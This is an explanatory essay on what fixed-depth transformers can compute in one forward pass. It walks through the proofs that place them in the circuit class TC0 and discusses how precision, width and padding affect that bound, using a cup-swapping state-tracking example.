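# What fixed-depth transformers cannot compute in one pass, and whether any goal depends on it

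## What a transformer computes in one pass, and how circuit classes measure it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every large language model in use today. It predicts what comes next in a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, and its designers fix the number of layers before training begins. A model with 80 layers uses all 80 whether a question is easy or hard. Theorists study the limits of such a fixed stack using circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the size and shape of the circuits that can solve them. Their best-known theorem shows that in one pass a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0, under modest assumptions about the transformer's arithmetic.

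### One forward pass

Before the network runs, a separate program cuts the text into $n$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input layer replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) that is the sum of a vector for the token itself and a vector for its position in the sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write this sum for token $w_i$ at position $i$ as $\mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$, a word embedding plus a positional encoding.

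Each layer consists of an attention step and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with matrices whose entries come from training. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ and scales it down by the square root of the key's length, which gives a score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

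$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, in which positions with higher scores get more weight. In language models, a mask removes later positions from the sum, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. It then multiplies their results by another matrix and adds the product to the vector already at position $i$.

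The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets every negative entry to zero, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to what was there. The new vectors go into the next layer. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to pick the next token. A forward pass is one run of this kind, from the input through all the layers to one next-token prediction. (Kolaitis and Sengupta leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step that shortens training. They warn that it can change a transformer's theoretical power drastically, depending on how one models it.)

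To compute the vector at position 900 in layer 5, the hardware needs the layer-4 vectors up to position 900 but no other vector from layer 5. It can therefore work on all $n$ positions of a layer at the same time, though it must compute the layers in order. A longer text means more work in each layer but no additional layers. The attention average is a sum of up to $n$ terms. Adding them one at a time would take more steps for a longer text, but circuits of the right kind can add them in a fixed number of steps.

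This parallelism makes it practical to train transformers at enormous scale, but it may also limit what they can compute. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove limits for transformers and speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar ones.

### Adding a list and following a list

Suppose the input is the list 3, 5, 2, 6 and the task is to add the numbers. If an attention head gives every position the same score, each weight is 1/4 and the head's output is the average, 4. Multiplying the average by the list's length gives the sum, 16. The order of the numbers doesn't affect the result, so no number has to be processed before another.

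Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under cup 1, and the task is to find where the ball ends up after a list of swaps. The order of the swaps matters. "Swap 1 and 2, then swap 2 and 3" takes the ball to place 3, while the same swaps in reverse order leave it at place 2. A plain average over the list loses the order, which the answer depends on. The obvious method is to go through the swaps one at a time, which takes as many steps as there are swaps. Computer scientists call this kind of problem state tracking, which means working out the current state of a system from a list of changes made to it. The practical examples in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) are following the characters in a story, following a chess game from its moves, and executing code.

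But a computer doesn't have to track the cups one swap at a time. Two consecutive swaps combine into a single rearrangement of the five cups, and a computer can combine all the neighboring pairs at once, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on. This reduces a list of 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in 10 rounds, and a list of a million in 20. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers in a transformer is fixed. Most complexity theorists think no method can do this in a fixed number of rounds, but nobody has proved it.

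### Depth, width and precision

A transformer's depth is its number of layers. Its width is the size of the vectors, heads and feed-forward blocks in each layer. Theorists hold the depth constant and often let the width grow with the length of the input.

Precision, the number of bits used to store each number, affects what a transformer can compute. With unlimited precision, a single number can hold an entire text, and early results found that such idealized transformers could compute anything a computer can, but no real machine has unlimited precision. A head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens needs weights of $1/n$, and with a constant number of bits, those weights round to zero for long enough texts. The usual compromise is log precision, where the number of bits is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Twenty bits, for example, are enough to number a million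 positions. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that log precision lets a vector point to a constant number of other positions but not store the whole input, so the computation has to stay spread out across positions.

Many theorems also assume hard attention instead of the softmax attention that deployed models use, because hard attention is easier to analyze. A hard attention head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score and, if several positions tie, either picks one of them or averages over them. How ties are handled affects the results, since a transformer whose heads each pick a single position is provably weaker than one whose heads can average. This is a large part of why papers on the subject can seem to contradict each other. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys the earlier literature and traces such apparent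 conflicts to differences in the papers' assumptions.

### Circuits as a measuring device

A circuit here is a network of gates, without loops, that turns input bits into an answer. Each gate computes a simple function of the bits that reach it. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is also the time it needs if each gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready. A transformer's forward pass closely matches this structure, because each layer corresponds to a few levels of gates and the number of levels doesn't depend on the length of the text.

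What the circuit can compute depends heavily on which gates it may use. The basic gates are AND, OR and NOT. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least a set number of its inputs are 1, so it can compute, for example, whether most of a thousand voters said yes.

With threshold gates, a circuit can add a list of numbers in a fixed number of steps, however long the list is. In the simplest case, the list is a thousand bits and the sum is the number of 1s. A thousand threshold gates read all the bits in parallel. The first fires if there is at least one 1, the second if there are at least two, and so on. For each number $k$, a NOT gate and an AND gate then check whether the sum is exactly $k$, by testing that it is at least $k$ and not at least $k+1$. Ten OR gates output the sum in binary, one for each digit, and each fires if the sum is one of the values of $k$ with a 1 in that digit. The circuit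 has about 3,000 gates, and no path through it is longer than four gates. For a million bits, it has about three million gates and is still four deep. Lists of longer numbers need a more elaborate construction, but its depth is also constant.

Each circuit handles inputs of only one length. To compare circuits with a program or a transformer, which accepts texts of many lengths, theorists use a circuit family, which has one circuit for each length. If the circuits in a family don't have to be related, the family can solve problems that no algorithm can. One such problem is whether program number $n$ in a numbered list of all computer programs ever halts, with the question encoded as a string of $n$ ones. The circuit for each length only needs the correct yes or no wired into it, and the definition of a circuit family doesn't require anyone to be able to find out which it is. Theorists exclude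 such families by requiring uniformity, which means that one simple program must be able to write out the circuit for any length it is given. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, that program must use very little memory.

The same definitions explain why the theorems concern inputs of growing length. For any single length there are finitely many possible inputs, so a large enough lookup table can store every answer, and no problem is hard. Difficulty appears only in how the required resources grow with length. A table for $n$ bits needs up to $2^n$ entries, but the standard classes allow only polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates stays below some fixed power of $n$. A problem is outside such a class if no combination of fixed depth and fixed power suffices for all lengths. Kolaitis and Sengupta therefore treat a transformer as accepting texts of any length, although real models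 have a context window that limits the size of their input. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their limits apply only once $n$ is large enough, and that a transformer may easily solve small instances of a hard problem.

### The classes from AC0 to P

Six classes of problems recur in this literature. *LED* (2026) defines a circuit class with the number $k$ in its name as allowing depth proportional to $(\log n)^k$, so 0 means constant depth and 1 means logarithmic depth.

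| Class | What it allows | An everyday example | Is there a proof that the next class is larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs per gate | Adding two long numbers | Yes |
| TC0 | The same, plus threshold gates | Adding up a whole list of numbers | No |
| NC1 | Polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates, with depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length | Following a ball under five cups through a list of swaps | No |
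| L | Programs with logarithmic memory, enough for a few pointers into the input | Checking whether two-way roads connect two towns | No |
| NL | The same, with guessing | Checking whether one-way streets lead from one address to another | No |
| P | Programs that run in polynomial time | Checking whether a conclusion follows from a list of if-then rules, some with several conditions | |

"Guessing" in NL means the program may pick its next turn at random, and the answer counts as yes if at least one possible series of turns reaches the destination.

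Each class contains the one before it. TC0 contains AC0 because it allows the same gates plus threshold gates. NC1 contains TC0 because a small, logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can replace each threshold gate, and any path meets only a constant number of threshold gates, so the total depth stays logarithmic. L contains NC1 if the circuit family is uniform, because a program with logarithmic memory can then walk through the circuit, working out each part as it gets there and remembering only its current place. NL contains L because a program that is allowed to guess can also run without guessing. P contains NL because a program with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many possible states, and a polynomial-time program can search them all.

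It is mostly unknown whether each class in the chain is strictly larger than the one below it. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit a 1984 paper by Furst, Saxe and Sipser for the only inclusion known to be strict, that of AC0 in TC0. No AC0 circuit family can tell whether most of its input bits are 1, but a single threshold gate can. There is no such proof above TC0. TC0 might even equal P, in which case every efficient program could be rewritten as a fixed number of parallel steps, though hardly anyone believes this. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation of constant from logarithmic depth as "widely believed to hold" and lists it among the fundamental open problems of the field. This open question bears on the cups example. A machine with a fixed number of states can follow the cups, and *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*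 (2025) notes that all problems of that sort lie in NC1, while nobody knows whether they all lie in TC0.

A proof doesn't seem close. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), no one has yet proved strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three. The nearest big advance came in November 2026, when Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. (NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check.) But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the circuits in that proof only add and multiply, so they could be much weaker than ordinary circuits. He adds that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

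### Complete problems

Theorists can't separate most of these classes, so they relate problems to one another instead. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it by a much easier computation. It is then a hardest problem in the class, because if it lies in a smaller class, so do all the others. The best-known examples are in NP. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that tens of thousands of problems reduce to one another, including finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other, coloring a map with three colors and planning a shortest tour, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

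The one-way-street problem is likewise complete for NL, as *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (2026) mentions in passing, and Merrill and Sabharwal identify the two-way-road problem as complete for L and the if-then-rule problem as complete for P. If TC0 circuits could solve the one-way-street problem, TC0 and NL would be the same class, along with everything between them. So if TC0 and NL differ, no TC0 circuit family solves that problem at every length, and neither does any transformer confined to TC0. Many impossibility results about transformers are conditional limits like this one, which depend on an unproven conjecture such as TC0 ≠ NC1.

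All of this concerns a single forward pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reads them back in runs many passes in a row and can compute more. Training can only choose the weights, and there may be functions that no choice of weights lets the model compute in one pass. Which functions are these, and does holding or pursuing any goal require computing one of them?

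## Why every fixed-depth transformer falls inside TC0

Suppose a transformer has $d$ layers and stores the vector at each position in at most $c\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a constant. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that polynomial-size threshold circuits can reproduce its output on every input, with a depth that depends on $d$ but not on $n$. They replaced each operation in the forward pass with a small circuit and counted how many of these circuits run in sequence. The proof holds for any weights, so it covers every model that training could produce with that architecture.

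### Tables for short numbers

Most operations in a forward pass take only a few numbers as input, and a circuit can perform any of them by looking up the answer in a table. With logarithms to base 2, a string of $c\log n$ bits has $2^{c\log n} = n^c$ possible values, so a table with one row for each value has polynomial size. The circuit has an AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 only on that input, and an OR gate for each digit of the answer. A circuit that squares a two-bit number, for example, needs four AND gates, for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. The squares are 0, 1, 4 and 9, so the OR gate for the units digit takes wires from the AND gates for 1 and 3, while the OR gate for the eights digit takes a wire only from the AND gate for 3. Including the NOT gates that flip input bits, any such circuit has three levels.

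A more complicated function only changes which AND gates connect to which OR gates, so multiplication, division and the exponential in softmax all take three levels at this precision. In Merrill and Sabharwal's model, the $c\log n$ bits hold the whole vector at a position, so a single table can map two vectors directly to the exponential of their attention score, without computing the query, the key and the dot product separately. Another table computes everything that happens at one position after attention, including the feed-forward block and layer normalization.

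These tables are very large. With 1,024 tokens and $c = 2$, each vector has 20 bits, so a table for a pair of vectors needs $2^{40}$ AND gates, or about a trillion. Each of the roughly one million pairs of positions needs its own copy, for a total of around $10^{18}$ gates. The circuit is impractical to build, but its size is only about $n^6$, and TC0 allows any fixed power of $n$.

### Sums of many numbers

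The attention average combines the vectors at all $n$ positions. Together they have $cn\log n$ bits, so a lookup table for them would have exponentially many rows. The circuit has to add the numbers instead, and this is the only step in the proof that needs threshold gates.

The standard method for adding many whole numbers is easiest to see in decimal. To add 100 eight-digit numbers, you can split each into four two-digit blocks and add each column of blocks separately. No column can total more than $100 \times 99 = 9{,}900$, so each column sum has at most four digits and extends into only one neighboring column. The sums of columns 1 and 3 therefore don't overlap and can be written side by side as a single long number. The sums of columns 2 and 4 form another, which leaves two numbers to add instead of 100.

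A circuit can do the same in binary with blocks of about $\log n$ bits. A column sum is then at most about $n^2$, so the circuit can use a separate threshold gate for each possible value and read off the sum in the same way as the bit-counting circuit in the previous section. It then adds the two remaining numbers using only AND, OR and NOT gates, because it can compute all the carries in parallel. A carry reaches a digit if both numbers have a 1 at some lower digit and, at each digit in between, at least one of them has a 1.

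Transformers compute with floating-point numbers (floats), which consist of some leading digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Merrill and Sabharwal use another table lookup to turn each float into a whole number, shifting it until no fractional digits remain. A 20-bit float with half its bits in the exponent becomes a whole number of at most 2,058 bits, and this length grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The circuit adds these whole numbers exactly, then keeps the leading digits of the result, with a relative error of at most 0.4% for 20-bit floats.

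### Counting the levels of a two-layer model

Let $a$ be the number of levels needed to add $n$ floats. At every stage of a two-layer transformer, the circuits for all positions run in parallel.

| Part of the model | What the circuits compute | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The vector for each token and its position | 3 |
| Layer 1 | The exponential of the score for every pair of positions | 3 |
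| | For each position, the sum of these exponentials | $a$ |
| | Each vector multiplied by its share of that sum | 3 |
| | The sum of the weighted vectors | $a$ |
| | The feed-forward block and the rest of the layer | 3 |
| Layer 2 | The same five stages again | $9 + 2a$ |
| Total | | $21 + 4a$ |

One more lookup turns the last vector into a token. For $d$ layers, the count in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is

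$$3 + (9 + 2a)\,d.$$

Additional attention heads run in parallel, so they add no levels. The theorem holds for any constant $a$. If $a$ were 20, the circuit for the two-layer model would be 101 levels deep whether the input had a thousand tokens or a billion. An 80-layer model would need 3,923 levels.

The circuit family must also be uniform. The program that writes out Merrill and Sabharwal's circuits loops over the layers and pairs of positions, printing the same few subcircuits repeatedly. It pads every copy of a subcircuit to the same size so that it can calculate any gate's number instead of storing it. To fill in a table, it runs the transformer's own function on each possible input in turn, so the theorem assumes that these functions need little memory, as ordinary feed-forward blocks do. The program has to store only a few counters, which fit in logarithmic memory.

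### Attention that picks and attention that averages

Earlier proofs assumed hard attention. In its unique form, each head copies the vector from a single position. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that such a transformer stays inside AC0, even with unlimited numerical precision. The extra precision doesn't help because the vectors can't take many different values. Each new vector depends only on the old vector at the same position and one copied vector per head. With two heads, a vector in layer 1 therefore depends on at most three tokens and a vector in layer 3 on at most 27, however long the text is. There are only polynomially many ways to choose 27 tokens and their positions, so a label of $O(\log n)$ bits can stand for each possible vector, and the circuit can again use tables. To find the highest score, the circuit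 compares all pairs of positions and uses an AND gate to check whether a given position scores higher than every other, so it needs no threshold gates.

These transformers can still do some useful things, such as recognizing palindromes. Hao and colleagues describe one that does this with two layers and a single head. Its first layer compares each letter with the letter at the mirror-image position, and its second layer searches for a mismatch. On "abcca", the first layer finds that the second and fourth letters differ, so the transformer rejects the word.

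Averaging hard attention goes beyond AC0. If every position ties for the highest score, the head outputs the average of the whole text, and comparing that average with 1/2 shows whether most of the input bits are 1. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) proved in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* that averaging transformers with floats stay inside TC0. They argue that this model is closer to real language models, since earlier work had found that the attention heads of pretrained models such as RoBERTa and T5 approximate this pattern. Merrill and Sabharwal then dropped the restriction on attention. Their proof uses a table to compute the scores, so it holds whether the heads use softmax or something else.

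Merrill and colleagues also report that if floats are replaced with fractions of unlimited length, the same averaging transformers can recognize every language, including those that no computer can. The result also depends on letting the functions inside each layer be almost anything, as long as the output isn't much longer than the input. One head can pack the entire text into a single fraction, and one of these arbitrary functions can then map that fraction to the right answer. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that with ordinary feed-forward blocks, averaging transformers without layer normalization stay within TC0 even with unlimited fractions. Adding $n$ fractions with different denominators can make the result about $n$ times as long, so after $L$ layers the numbers have on the order of $n^L$ times as many bits as at the start. Since $L$ is fixed, this is polynomial,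 and threshold circuits can handle it.

### More precision

Softmax attention needs a different argument, because an exponential is generally not a fraction and the circuit has to approximate it. Chiang allows polynomially many bits for each number. At that precision a lookup table would be exponentially large, so he builds arithmetic circuits instead. They rely on a 2002 result by Hesse, Allender and Barrington that threshold circuits can multiply $n$ numbers together in constant depth. This makes it possible to compute the exponential from its Taylor series:

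$$\exp x \approx 2^k \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \frac{r^i}{i!}, \qquad r = x - k\ln 2$$

To compute $e^x$, the circuit writes $x = k\ln 2 + r$, where $k$ is an integer and $r$ lies between 0 and $\ln 2$. The series for $e^r$ converges quickly in this range, so the number of terms $N$ only has to be proportional to the number of bits. Each power $r^i$ is a product of copies of $r$, so the circuit can compute all the terms in parallel and then add them. Multiplying the result by $2^k$ only changes the exponent of the float. Square roots, which layer normalization needs, have a similar series.

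Adding floating-point numbers also gets harder, because an exponent with polynomially many bits can shift a number by exponentially many places. Chiang groups numbers of similar magnitude, adds each group exactly, and shows that at most the two largest group sums can affect the rounded total.

Softmax transformers with polynomially many bits per number are therefore also in TC0. Chiang accepts that nobody could compute with such precision in practice, but the result matters because earlier proofs left open whether transformers "as defined on paper using real numbers" could compute functions outside TC0. They can't if their output is always at least $2^{-\mathrm{poly}(n)}$ from the boundary between yes and no. The proof leaves out only exact real-number transformers that decide some inputs by a smaller margin, which no physical machine could reliably detect.

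### Fixed precision

Real models use the same number of bits for every text length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, calculated that with $p$ bits per number, a head can give nonzero weight to at most $2^{2^p}$ tokens. Spreading attention evenly stops working at about 2,000 tokens in an 8-bit format and at about 67 million in the common float16 format. In bfloat16, which uses more of its 16 bits for the exponent, the limit is above $10^{40}$ tokens. A 16-bit model can still average over any text it is likely to read, which is why they treat log precision as the more realistic assumption.

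On longer texts, the power of a fixed-precision transformer depends on when it rounds. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, assume that a head computes its averages exactly and rounds only the result. They prove that such a transformer can recognize only what a counting logic can express, which is strictly less than TC0. The logic can express that a text has twice as many 1s as 0s, but it can't express that one position comes before another. It can use only the remainder when a position's number is divided by some constant.

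The logic therefore cannot recognize a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, though TC0 circuits easily can. For any formula in the logic, let $M$ be the product of all the constants it divides by. Take $M$ zeros followed by $M$ ones, and swap the first 0 with the first 1. The two symbols are exactly $M$ places apart, so the swap changes neither the remainders nor the counts. The formula gives the same answer for both strings, though only the original has the right form.

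If the hardware rounds after every addition, the model can do even less. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a tiny float format that can represent 8 and 10 but not 9. In that format, $(1+4)+5$ equals 10, but $1+(4+5)$ equals 8, because 9 rounds down to 8. The paper's models add numbers in increasing order, and after enough copies of the same float, adding another no longer changes the sum. A head can therefore count each kind of token only up to a fixed cap. The paper studies the original transformer design, in which one stack of layers reads the input and another writes the output, without positional encodings. Such a model can recognize exactly the properties that depend only on the capped counts. For example, it can check whether a text contains precisely five a's, but not whether it contains more a's than b's.

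Li and Cotterell showed a limit on models with a single masked stack, the design behind most current language models. At fixed precision and without positional encodings, these models can recognize only what can be recognized by a finite-state machine that never returns to a state it has left.

### The theorem as a formula

There is an equivalent version of the theorem that doesn't mention circuits. In their paper on logic, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every log-precision transformer that answers yes or no can be rewritten as one sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers. Such a sentence makes statements about positions in the text. It can claim that a position with some property exists ($\exists$), that all positions have it ($\forall$), or that at least half of them do ($\mathsf{M}$). It can also compare positions and read the binary digits of a position's number. Their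 example describes a block of a's followed by an equally long block of b's:

$$\mathsf{M}i.\,a(i)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{M}j.\,b(j)\ \wedge\ \neg\exists k,\ell.\,\big(a(k)\wedge b(\ell)\wedge \ell<k\big)$$

In words, at least half of the tokens are a, at least half are b, and no b comes before an a. The string "aaaabbbb" passes. "aaabbbbb" fails because it has too few a's, and "baaaabbb" fails because a b comes first.

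Sentences translate directly into circuits. An $\exists$ becomes an OR gate with one input for each position, a $\forall$ becomes an AND gate, and an $\mathsf{M}$ becomes a threshold gate. Nested quantifiers become further levels of gates. The sentence doesn't change with the length of the text, so the circuit's depth doesn't either. Barrington, Immerman and Straubing showed in 1990 that these sentences describe exactly the problems in TC0 under a strict form of uniformity, in which a program must answer any question about a single gate or wire in logarithmic time. To apply this result, Merrill and Sabharwal first had to show that their transformer circuits meet this stricter condition.

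A forward pass can therefore be reduced to a single division. For any transformer of this kind and any input, simple formulas define two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ and a position $i$ such that the transformer's answer is the $i$-th binary digit of $\lfloor a/b \rfloor$.

### How much TC0 contains

The theorem is an upper bound. It shows that a forward pass can't solve any problem outside TC0, but it doesn't show that transformers can solve every problem inside it, or that training would find the right weights for those they can solve. It covers only one pass, because the proof no longer applies once a model takes its own output as input.

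TC0 is larger than "constant depth" may suggest. It contains majority, and it contains parity because a circuit can count the 1s and check whether the last binary digit of the count is 1. A circuit can sort a list by counting how many items are smaller than each one, which gives that item's position. It can also multiply long numbers by adding shifted copies of one of them. Division took much longer to settle, and Hesse proved only in 2001 that uniform TC0 contains it. The theorem therefore doesn't explain any mistakes a model makes when it multiplies two long numbers in a single pass.

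Merrill and Sabharwal prove a partial converse in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They construct a transformer with $2d$ layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth $d$, provided that the input contains a description of the circuit. Each level of gates takes two layers. In the first, every token that represents a wire retrieves the value of the gate where the wire starts. In the second, each gate averages the values on its incoming wires and compares the result with its threshold. A transformer can therefore carry out any TC0 computation if the prompt describes the circuit. Without that description, the transformer's own weights have to implement the computation.

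It is unknown whether fixed-depth transformers can solve every problem in TC0. On an input of length $n$, an attention head compares at most $n^2$ pairs of positions, but a TC0 circuit may have $n^{10}$ gates, or any other fixed power of $n$. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that ordinary transformers miss part of TC0 for this reason, unless small threshold circuits turn out to be as powerful as large ones. If the input also includes polynomially many padding tokens, which are blank tokens that only give the model more positions to compute in, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

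### Which design choices matter

Because padding turns the upper bound into an equality, Svete and colleagues can use padded transformers to test which features of the architecture affect its power. They require only that the vector at each position has at least about $\log n$ bits in total, enough to tell $n$ positions apart. Beyond that, choosing softmax or averaging attention makes no difference, and neither does making the vectors longer, up to polynomial length. Precision does matter, because padded transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0 when the bits per number stay constant, and reach TC0 when they grow with the logarithm of the input length. Further precision adds nothing. The only other major factor they identify is depth, when it grows with the input.

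Precision and width are therefore not interchangeable. Suppose two padded models each have about $\log n$ bits per position, but the first stores them as a few precise numbers and the second as many coarse ones. The first is strictly more powerful, and this doesn't depend on any conjecture, because AC0 is known to be smaller than TC0. The second fails at counting because none of its numbers can hold a count that keeps growing. Svete and colleagues point out that only the numbers computed during the forward pass need the extra precision. The weights can stay coarse, which fits the common practice of storing weights in fewer bits than the computation uses.

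Their equalities for constant depth allow different weights for each input length, as long as a simple program can generate them all. A deployed model uses the same weights for every length. The upper bound still applies to it, but some of the constructions may not. For example, Svete and colleagues imitate averaging attention with softmax by sharpening the softmax as the input gets longer. They leave open whether a softmax transformer with a single set of weights can do the same.

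## What more width, more data and finite inputs change

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem holds for any weights, so no dataset, loss function or optimizer can make a fixed-depth transformer compute a function outside TC0 in one pass. Better data can help training find a better function among those the architecture allows. But if following the five cups is outside TC0, every such model gets some lists of moves wrong, even after training on a trillion solved lists.

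Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using this argument in reverse to test conjectures. Researchers could train a transformer on a problem that is probably outside TC0 and see whether it generalizes perfectly to instances harder than those it trained on. If it did, that would be a hint that the problem is in TC0 after all, but not proof, since any test stops at some length.

### Polynomial and exponential width

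In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) let the vectors of a fixed-depth transformer grow with the input length $n$, up to any fixed power of $n$. They prove that the transformer stays inside TC0, provided that a program with logarithmic memory can generate the weights for each length.

Extra width mostly adds terms to sums, and a circuit can add many terms in parallel. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the longest chain of dependent operations in one pass, if each operation combines two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, it is roughly

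$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

In a transformer with 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, the chain has about 6,880 steps. Doubling the width adds 320 steps, while doubling the number of layers adds 6,880.

At constant precision, width provably can't fully replace depth. London and Kanade (2025) show in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that for any number of layers, some larger number lets a transformer compute more, even if both models get polynomially many padding tokens. The proof uses a 1986 theorem by Håstad about AC0 circuits and doesn't depend on any conjecture.

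With exponential width, the limit disappears, because a single layer can store the answer to every possible input. Suppose the input is $n$ bits and attention has collected them all at the last position. The feed-forward block then needs one hidden unit for each of the $2^n$ possible inputs. The unit for input $a$ computes

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - \text{number of places where } x \text{ differs from } a\big),$$

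which is 1 if the actual input $x$ equals $a$ and 0 otherwise. The weight from that unit to the output is the right answer for $a$.

For 20-bit inputs, this takes 1,048,576 units and about 23 million parameters, a small model by current standards. For 200-bit inputs, it takes about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ units, or roughly ten billion for every atom in the Earth. If the function has no pattern to exploit, training also needs an example for every row of the table. Sheffield and colleagues limit their circuits to $10^{26}$ gates because without a limit every function would have a shallow circuit. They add that complexity theorists doubt there is a good general way to replace depth with modest extra width.

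The cups show how expensive the exchange can be. Five cups have 120 possible rearrangements, so a table that combines two of them into one has 14,400 rows. For a list of 1,024 rearrangements, combining in pairs takes ten rounds, and bigger tables need fewer:

| Rounds | Rearrangements that each table combines | Rows in each table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14,400 |
| 5 | 4 | 207 million |
| 2 | 32 | about $3 \times 10^{66}$ |
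| 1 | 1,024 | about $10^{2129}$ |

Cutting the number of rounds from ten to five is feasible, but cutting it from five to two takes too much width. For any fixed number of rounds $r$, a table has about $120^{n^{1/r}}$ rows, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$. A method that needs much less width may exist, but nobody has found one.

### Depth and width for longer inputs

A model with a fixed number of layers can still solve these problems up to some length. For any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as following the cups, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers that handles every input of up to $n$ tokens. By this formula, 29 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 77 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 tokens for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, but the formula requires one more layer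 in each case.)

For one-way streets between $n$ towns, the construction needs $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 18$ layers. That allows 128 towns with 32 layers and about 2.1 billion with 80, which the paper calls practically unbounded. But the construction also uses $n^3$ padding tokens, about two million for 128 towns and $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion, so the context window would limit the number of towns long before depth did.

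They also trained transformers to track rearrangements of five objects, using only the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. Each model trained on 100 million sequences and had to give the combined rearrangement at every token. The researchers then recorded the longest length at which it was still at least 95% accurate, keeping the best of several runs. One series of models had width 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, and the other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. The results fit two simple formulas, where $d$ is the number of layers, $w$ the width and $n$ the length reached:

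$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad\qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7$$

Doubling the length therefore takes about five more layers, while doubling the width of a 6-layer model adds only about seven tokens.

| Length to reach | Layers needed at width 512 | Width needed with 6 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 16 | 840,000 |
| 300 | 24 | $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 1,000 | 32 | $4 \times 10^{43}$ |

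Most of the last column is extrapolation, because the experiment covered only four widths and none above 1,024. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that width must grow exponentially with length, but their theorem implies only that it must grow faster than any polynomial, assuming the problem is outside TC0. The two-round tables for the cups grow more slowly than exponentially, as $120^{\sqrt n}$, so a model with enough layers for two rounds could in principle need less width than the fit predicts.

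The depth results are closer to the theory's prediction, since 4.8 layers per doubling is near the construction's 4. But the trained models handled much longer inputs than the construction guarantees. With 24 layers, the formula guarantees 16 tokens, while the fit gives about 300. The construction is therefore a poor guide to the exact length at which a real model starts to fail, even allowing for the 5% errors the experiment accepted.

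### The objection from finite inputs

Every deployed model has a fixed size and a limited context window, so it can read only finitely many inputs. A circuit family can store a table of answers for each input length up to that limit and answer "no" to anything longer. This family has constant depth, and its size is polynomial because the tables stop growing. Every function on the inputs a real model can read is therefore in TC0, and even in AC0, so the theorem seems to rule out nothing for real models.

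The theorem alone doesn't rule out any function for a particular model at a particular length. The same is true of most of complexity theory, since every physical computer has finite memory and a table could replace any program on it. The theorems describe how the required size grows. A table with $10^{60}$ rows has constant size in the mathematical sense, but nobody can build it. If following the cups is outside TC0, a developer who keeps the depth fixed and lets the size grow polynomially with the input will fail on some list at some length.

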